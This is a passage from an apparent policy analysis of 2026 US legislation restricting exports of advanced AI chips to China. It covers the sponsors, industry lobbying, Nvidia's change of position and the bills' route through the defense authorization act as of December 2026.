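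Senator Elizabeth Warren, the lead Democrat on the Senate version of OVERWATCH, also worries about American industry. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) quotes her warning that when America exports technology, China "copies it, and puts us out of business." That argument applies better to chipmaking machines than to chips, because Huawei can take an H200 apart but would still lack TSMC's manufacturing process.

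Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who introduced the SAFE Chips Act with Pete Ricketts, wants the world to build its AI on American technology. David Sacks wants that too, but would include China. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire stresses coordination with allies, and Andy Kim of New Jersey wants Congress to strengthen the export control system. Among the Republicans, Tom Cotton of Arkansas has cosponsored both bills. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania cosponsored the SAFE Chips Act and later backed OVERWATCH's limits on remote access.

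Many Democrats also distrust this president's dealmaking. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Warren charged that Jensen Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" stood to profit from selling out (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Gregory Meeks has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia toward the new White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. The timing doesn't show that the gift led to the approval.

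Testimony from Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, added to the critics' case. According to a House committee's summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia sent them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, which proposed edits, and Teter explained their position on a call with US agencies. Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed license conditions with applicants, but the applicant here was Nvidia, and the conditions were meant to limit what the Chinese buyers could do. It is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

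Republican sponsors avoid accusing the president. Ricketts presented the SAFE Chips Act as "codifying President Trump's current AI chip limitations," according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, and Banks said OVERWATCH would "bolster President Trump's national security strategy." This wording lets a Republican vote to restrict the president without appearing to oppose him. Within four days, Trump approved the H200, which made the wording awkward for Ricketts, but he kept pushing for limits and later cosponsored OVERWATCH.

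### Which groups and companies have endorsed a bill

Mast's press release lists three "industry groups" in support of OVERWATCH: FDD Action, American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation. None of them is a trade association for chipmakers or AI companies. FDD Action lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy. American Compass is a conservative economic think tank skeptical of free trade. Its chief economist, Oren Cass, warned against selling off America's lead "for short-term profit." Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safety rules. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the group has also endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking equipment.

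FDD Action makes the most detailed case of the three. Its *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites Chinese technology founders who say that a shortage of computing power limits them more than a shortage of money or engineers. It quotes Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leads, estimating that American computing resources might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours." The group also argues that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for chips. That concern was more pressing when the H200 sales began than in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China. It would return if sales resumed while factory capacity was short.

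AI developers have been more willing to support the policy than to endorse a particular bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His position matches the aims of OVERWATCH and MATCH, but it isn't an endorsement of either bill's thresholds or exemptions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese AI developers and needs large numbers of advanced chips.

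Microsoft has praised a provision without endorsing a whole bill, and the legislation could both help and hurt the company. OVERWATCH would make it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centers in most countries. But *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, names Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that the three bills could hurt, because both are trying to build data centers overseas.

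### The opponents' case

Chipmakers have to pay for the next generation of chips largely from sales of the current one. Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who regrets the 1998 satellite law, argues in Townhall that foreign sales also keep specialized suppliers in business. If Congress closes a large market, money for research shifts from American companies to the Chinese companies that take over that market.

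Nvidia's loss depends on how much it could have sold in China. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October, but Huang puts the Chinese market at $50 billion. If that is a yearly figure, it is roughly a tenth of Nvidia's sales at their current rate. Losing that much would be serious for most companies, but Nvidia could still outspend any rival on research. Beijing has already caused part of this loss by discouraging purchases.

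Opponents also fear losing customers outside China. Switching is expensive for a company that has built its software around one make of chip, so a customer who chooses Huawei may stay for years. Industry executives say the three bills would discourage export deals of every kind, especially if tracking becomes mandatory, and trade groups warn that Chinese competitors would gain global market share. This objection is stronger against the Chip Security Act, which affects buyers everywhere, than against a ban on licenses for China.

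The best-known criticism from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents large American chip companies, is about tracking. In March 2026 the SIA called the Chip Security Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Opponents of all three bills have repeated the phrase, but it doesn't apply to OVERWATCH's performance limits. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster acknowledges that they put nothing in writing.

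AMD has kept a lower profile than Nvidia, but its interests are similar. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. OVERWATCH would let AMD apply to sell its MI325X to China, but not a comparable new chip.

The argument about presidential authority appeals to people who have no stake in chip sales. They can argue that the president needs something to bargain with and that voters hold the president alone responsible for the results of talks with Beijing. On this view, Congress would take away the president's options without taking responsibility for the negotiations.

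### What the lobbying filings show

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and the number of its lobbyists rose from four to 34. The SIA spent $1.8 million in 2025, its highest total ever, including $250,000 on outside firms. These figures come from disclosure filings described in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. CBS News puts the whole effort at nearly $10.5 million, which presumably covers more than one year, since the two totals for 2025 add up to less than $7 million.

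The filings list the subjects that lobbyists discussed but do not divide the money among them. At the December hearing, Senator Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, Banks's 2025 bill to give American buyers priority in buying chips. Nvidia spent about that much on all its federal lobbying that year, so it must have spent less on this one bill.

The SIA's political action committee has given legislators modest sums. Its largest recipient, Representative Michael McCaul of Texas, got $11,000 over ten years. The committee also gave $2,500 to Meeks, who wrote the RESTRICT Act, which would ban the sales.

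Access to officials may have mattered more than money. People familiar with Teter's work told CBS News that he sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, several times a day. A former SIA official said Nvidia would not even let the association tell policymakers that it understood their national security concerns. The sources are unnamed, and some clearly dislike Teter. Nvidia describes him as forthright and respectful.

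Nvidia also pressured critics in the policy world. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, wrote online in August 2025 that Nvidia was arming China's military. Hammond says the company then emailed his boss to complain that the foundation was not living up to its ideals, according to Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*.

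### The January 2026 campaign

In January 2026, conservative commentators attacked OVERWATCH on social media. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, urged lawmakers to "kill the bill" and called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight," according to Newsmax. She argued that the bill would take control from a president who was blocking China's access to chips, and that a Democratic House under Hakeem Jeffries could then approve sales.

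Both claims were wrong. The administration was opening H200 sales to China that same month. The bill would have let Congress object to a license but not grant one, and it would not have stopped Trump from refusing sales. Loomer correctly predicted that Democrats would win the House, but Jeffries has since said he strongly supports the restrictions.

Mast dismissed the criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points," and told Sacks, who had endorsed a critical post, that he would advise Trump against selling H200s. Mast's claim about where the arguments came from is not evidence that Nvidia paid anyone to make them. Lobbying filings cannot show whether it did, because federal law requires disclosure of direct contacts with officials but not of money spent persuading the public, such as payments to commentators who oppose a bill. People loyal to Trump also had their own reasons to attack a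 bill that limited the president's power.

### Nvidia's change of position

US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Megaspeed scandal gave the bills' supporters an opening. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, spoke of "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The January 2026 export rule relies on Nvidia to screen its customers, and the scandal weakens the argument for doing so. But it concerns smuggling, which is already illegal, so it does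 not show that licensed sales are a mistake.

On November 30, the day before Huang faced House investigators, Nvidia announced a different policy. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and how many, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. It would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks where chips are. It also backed giving American and allied buyers priority, Moran (2026) reported in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*.

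Nvidia's clearest reversal was on remote access. It said it would support a law authorizing the November rule on overseas data centers. Three weeks earlier, The Information had described the company as one of the strongest opponents of such curbs, according to The Korea Times.

The company's position on direct sales to China changed less. Nvidia accepts that Congress has the right to set limits, but that does not commit it to supporting the limits in OVERWATCH. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* notes that the limits Nvidia described would change over time, so its statement is consistent with hoping to sell better chips to China later. In testimony prepared for the House, Huang conceded that not "every sale should be permitted," but the excerpts quoted in IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says US Government Never Warned Him* do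 not identify any sale or buyer he would refuse. Huang also repeated his argument that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market.

At the public Senate hearing two days later, Huang said he had not seen "clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics," according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. He also said American companies should get the best chips. Banks asked why Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, which Huang had publicly called "detrimental" to the United States a year earlier. According to Eastland, Huang replied that he did not remember saying so and did not know the bill's details. The exchange suggests that Nvidia had accepted the general principle without deciding which laws it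 could support.

Nvidia gave up little by changing its tone. It had already stopped shipping licensed H200s, and Trump was refusing to let it sell Blackwells. The announcement would be better evidence of a lasting change if Nvidia kept to it once Beijing started buying again.

### Trump on Blackwell sales

Trump has often said that China should not have Blackwell chips. But in November, during a visit to China, he told Fox News that he would allow the sales in two or three years if he were still president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He said American companies would have something better by then.

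Two years from that interview is November 2028, two months before his term ends. An 18-month ban starting at the end of 2026 would expire before then, so signing the bill would not interfere with his stated plan for Blackwells. If the 18 months is only a waiting period before officials may change the limit, they would have to complete the bill's procedure before he could sell the chips. The bill could restrict him more on the H200, which he has already chosen to sell.

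Trump and the sponsors also judge a chip's age differently. Trump compares Blackwells with newer American chips such as Rubin, but Blackwells are still far ahead of what China can make. The B200's TPP is 4.5 times that of Huawei's Ascend 950. By his standard, a chip could become safe to sell while China still had nothing close to it.

Trump's administration has helped write the bill but has not endorsed it. Mast said in November that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. A year earlier, the White House had backed Nvidia's effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill. Trump also remains loyal to Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

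### What could divide each side

The bills' supporters agree more firmly on banning exports of Blackwell chips than on banning exports of the H200. The SAFE Chips Act and Meeks's bill would ban H200 exports, while OVERWATCH would allow them after certifications. A proposal to ban exports of every chip better than the H20 would keep the support of most Democrats. It might lose Republicans who are willing to limit Trump's future choices but not to overturn a decision he has made.

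Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," while Mast wants America to win an arms race. Denying chips to China serves both aims, but they would probably disagree about a law that slowed American companies. Exports to the Gulf could also cause disputes, because OVERWATCH would speed up shipments to many friendly countries, while Meeks's bill would keep license requirements for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

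Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and plan to investigate Nvidia's dealings with the administration. Republican sponsors can support a chip limit more easily if it is seen as Trump's policy than if it is seen as a response to his conduct, so they have a reason to finish the bill before the investigations begin.

Chipmakers want as many buyers as possible, while companies that rent out computing power or train models want more chips for themselves. A bill that only gave American buyers priority could win over some large technology companies, but a tracking mandate could lead them to side with Nvidia again. There is also tension within the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). A former official told CBS News that people had grown frustrated with the association for just echoing Nvidia, and Nvidia's new tracking policy makes it harder for the group to argue that tracking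 might be infeasible.

Conservatives who object on grounds of presidential authority would have little basis for their objection if Trump signed the bill. The argument about Huawei would still apply, and it would become stronger if Chinese chipmakers solved their memory shortage and began looking for customers abroad.

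## From committee vote to the defense bill

As of December 4, 2026, House and Senate negotiators had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act in the annual defense bill, but neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced two weeks before OVERWATCH, had stalled.

### How the GAIN AI Act fell out in 2025

An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, had come close to passing by the same route. In October 2025 the Senate added it to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 in a package of "noncontroversial amendments," according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, however, opposed the act.

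The House version had no such provision, as Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) noted. So House negotiators had no provision of their own to defend. Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove the Senate's, and the negotiators dropped it in December.

Negotiators also dropped a proposal to override state AI laws, even though Trump and leading Republicans supported it, MeriTalk reported when the compromise text came out. An addition to the defense bill that divides the negotiators is therefore at risk whether the president supports or opposes it.

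The office of Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored GAIN AI, says the administration put the bill's core principles into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. But Commerce can repeal that rule.

### Why OVERWATCH moved and SAFE did not

Timing hurt the SAFE Chips Act. When senators introduced it on December 4, 2025, its ban on H200 sales to China matched government policy. Four days later Trump approved those sales, so any Republican who voted for the bill would have been voting to overturn his decision. Representative Mast introduced OVERWATCH after the approval, and that bill left a way for the sales to go ahead.

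Mast also chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, so he could put his own bill on its agenda. On January 21, 2026, the committee approved it 42 to 2. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no without speaking at the meeting. A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present" and warned that "Congress is not a good regulator," Roll Call reported. Issa wanted Congress to review a sale when a company first applies for a license, so that a late objection would not disrupt production. Mast's June text kept the review in the 30 days before Commerce approves the license.

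The committee would probably have rejected a ban on H200 sales. At the same meeting, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling the chip to China endangers national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, had a bill before the committee that would ban the sales outright, but the committee had not scheduled a markup, where members amend and vote on a bill. Meeks supported Mast's bill as a compromise because it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years and delay H200 sales.

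Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30. Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto joined them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Cotton, Ricketts and Shaheen, three of the six senators behind the SAFE Chips Act, were now backing a weaker bill, presumably because it had already passed a House committee by a wide margin and had a chairman's support.

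### Why sponsors use the defense bill

A stand-alone chip bill needs time on the floor of both chambers, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had publicly opposed OVERWATCH. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for about half a century, so its leaders make time for one. Members who care little about chips will vote for the act because of the military pay and programs in it. The 1997 computer threshold, the 1998 satellite transfer and the 2019 conditions on Huawei became law as part of these acts, and President Clinton signed the first two despite objecting to them.

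Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the same of Trump, who wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes West as saying that Trump "is going to have to sign" nearly anything Congress puts in the bill. "Have to" is too strong, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it left legal protections for social media companies in place. Congress overrode that veto on January 1, 2021.

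The disadvantage of this route is that the chip provisions stall whenever the bill does. This happened twice in the summer of 2026, both times over matters unrelated to chips.

### Mast's amendment in the House

In June Mast turned OVERWATCH into an amendment to the House defense bill. Under House practice, the Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer to a major bill, and the Speaker's party dominates that committee. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) gives June 18 as the deadline for submitting amendments. Mast's text is dated June 27, so it was either late or a revision of an earlier filing. Neither would have ruled it out, because the committee's July list includes both late and revised amendments.

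On June 29 the committee cleared more than 300 amendments and blocked others, including a bipartisan plan for an energy security bureau at the State Department, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The next day, 14 Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate. The Association of Defense Communities' *NDAA Stalls in House* (2026) noted that their complaints were unrelated to the defense bill. Speaker Mike Johnson had bundled it with other legislation, including the SAVE America Act, an election bill.

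House leaders tried again in July with another rule that allowed only listed amendments. The House passed the bill on July 22. The vote was 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Mast's amendment probably did not make it into that bill. MeriTalk's account of the bill's technology provisions covers AI incident reports and quantum computing but not chip exports. In a letter publicized by American Compass, supporters asked Congress to keep three chip provisions in the final bill, and they located those provisions only in the Senate's package. If the amendment was left out, OVERWATCH entered negotiations in only one chamber's draft, as GAIN AI had a year earlier. This time, though, its author chaired the House committee that negotiators would have to consult.

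### The Senate package and the cut to 18 months

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own defense bill in June by a vote of 18 to 9. By mid-July, Senate Republicans had agreed to put OVERWATCH in the manager's amendment, a large set of additions that the senators in charge of a bill assemble so the chamber can adopt them together. The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act went in with it.

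This version shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months, according to a news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted on July 15. The 18 months may limit only how soon Commerce can change the thresholds. Banks mentioned the new period when he announced the agreement but did not explain the cut. The cut may have been a concession to the administration, which had not taken a public position on the bill and would gain more freedom before Trump's term ends. Or the senators may have returned to the 18 months in the original House bill.

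On July 14, the day Banks announced the agreement, the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning debate on the defense bill, ten votes short of the 60 required. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost. The bill, which contained the chip limits, was still stalled in late September, partly because of Democratic votes. Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit to Washington at that time to demand votes on the limits, Roll Call reported.

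An outside bill can benefit from being included in the manager's amendment even if the Senate never votes on the amendment. In September 2024, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee filed a similar package of 93 amendments. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), a law firm's briefing, the package would be part of the negotiations with the House, along with the committee's bill. The Senate never passed its own version that year, but Congress still enacted a defense act in December.

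### Who must agree, and where a provision can drop out

According to Akin Gump, each of the 93 amendments in the 2024 package had the support of both parties, the Senate's leaders and the committees with jurisdiction. Committee support is important for chip limits because the Armed Services Committees write the defense bill, but the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee are responsible for export controls. The leaders of those two committees expect to be able to refuse export control amendments, since they would lose control of the subject if other committees could legislate on it without asking.

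In the House, Mast and Meeks both supported OVERWATCH. In the Senate, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, was a lead sponsor, but the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, was not a sponsor.

| Stage | Who can stop an outside provision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House floor | The Rules Committee, or a majority of members | Mast's amendment apparently failed to get into the House bill in 2026 |
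| Senate manager's amendment | Either party's managers, Senate leaders or the committee of jurisdiction | GAIN AI got in during 2025 and OVERWATCH in 2026 |
| Negotiations between the chambers | Leaders of either chamber or the committees of jurisdiction, often under pressure from the White House | Negotiators dropped GAIN AI in 2025 and kept OVERWATCH in 2026 |
| Final votes | A House majority, or 41 senators who refuse to end debate | Neither chamber had voted by December 4, 2026 |
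| President's desk | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto | The bill had not reached Trump by December 4, 2026 |

Opponents have their best chance of removing a provision during the negotiations, which are mostly private and where they need to persuade only one of a handful of leaders. In open debate they would have to win a vote, and OVERWATCH passed its only committee vote by a margin of 40. In September, industry groups wrote to the leaders asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill.

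Negotiators can also weaken a provision without removing it. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The negotiated version lets them do so with US permission, according to Eastland.

### How the Nvidia controversy moved legislators

OVERWATCH had already been in the Senate package for more than three months when the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive began, but the controversy made the bill harder to remove during the negotiations.

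On October 29, 2026, The New York Times published an allegation, attributed to US intelligence officials, that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Jensen Huang. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8, resigned four days later and returned after Trump pressed Nvidia's board, according to Lau and colleagues. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that China denies Alice Huang is a spy and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang says he never believed she was one. Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List on November 23.

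Legislators used the affair to question how the administration licenses chips. On November 19, Mast released the records of Commerce's approvals for Chinese buyers, which included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The records show only what Commerce was willing to approve, since none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Banks and Warren demanded a national security review of Nvidia's China licenses.

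Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then supported putting chip restrictions in the final defense bill. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged quick action, according to The Business Times. Their support was the main change from 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got GAIN AI removed and most Republicans stayed quiet about the H200 sales that followed.

The controversy was one of several reasons for the change. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, five days after the first report about Alice Huang. Their victory gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms of a chip law while they still controlled the text. Nvidia's softer position at the end of November also helped, though that was probably due in part to the controversy.

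### The position on December 4, 2026

Scott approved the chip provisions on Thursday, December 3, shortly before opening the Senate hearing with Jensen Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. Eastland attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who expected negotiators to release the defense bill within days.

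As of December 4, negotiators had not released the text, neither chamber had voted on it, and Trump had not publicly endorsed the chip provisions. Lau and colleagues described the version lawmakers circulated in November as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Eastland described the negotiated version as a ban of at least 18 months. Both descriptions would fit a permanent ban with an 18-month lock, but negotiators could also have shortened the ban between the two reports.

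Before the hearing, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 percent. Scott's approval should raise that estimate, since it removed the last known objection inside Congress. The measures now depend mostly on the defense bill as a whole, because members usually have to accept or reject the negotiators' final text as a unit. A senator who dislikes only the chip limits is unlikely to vote against military pay because of them, but disputes over Iran or spending could still delay the bill.

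### If the bill is not law by January

The current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number and send it back through committee, and the 42 to 2 vote would have no formal effect.

If both chambers pass the defense bill in time, Trump can still sign it after January 3. The Constitution gives the president ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign a bill or return it with a veto. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto." Trump could use a pocket veto if the defense bill reached him after about December 22, so the sponsors have a reason to want it passed well before Christmas.

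In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Meeks and Warren are in line to chair the two committees responsible for export controls. Since Meeks wanted to ban H200 sales and supported OVERWATCH as a compromise, the House would probably start with a stricter bill.

Such a bill would be hard to enact. Even if every Democrat supported it, it would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto with all members voting, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Many Republicans backed OVERWATCH in committee, but that bill let H200 sales continue. The sponsors could attach a new version to the next defense bill, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027. Until then, Commerce could allow Blackwell sales to China by changing its own rules.
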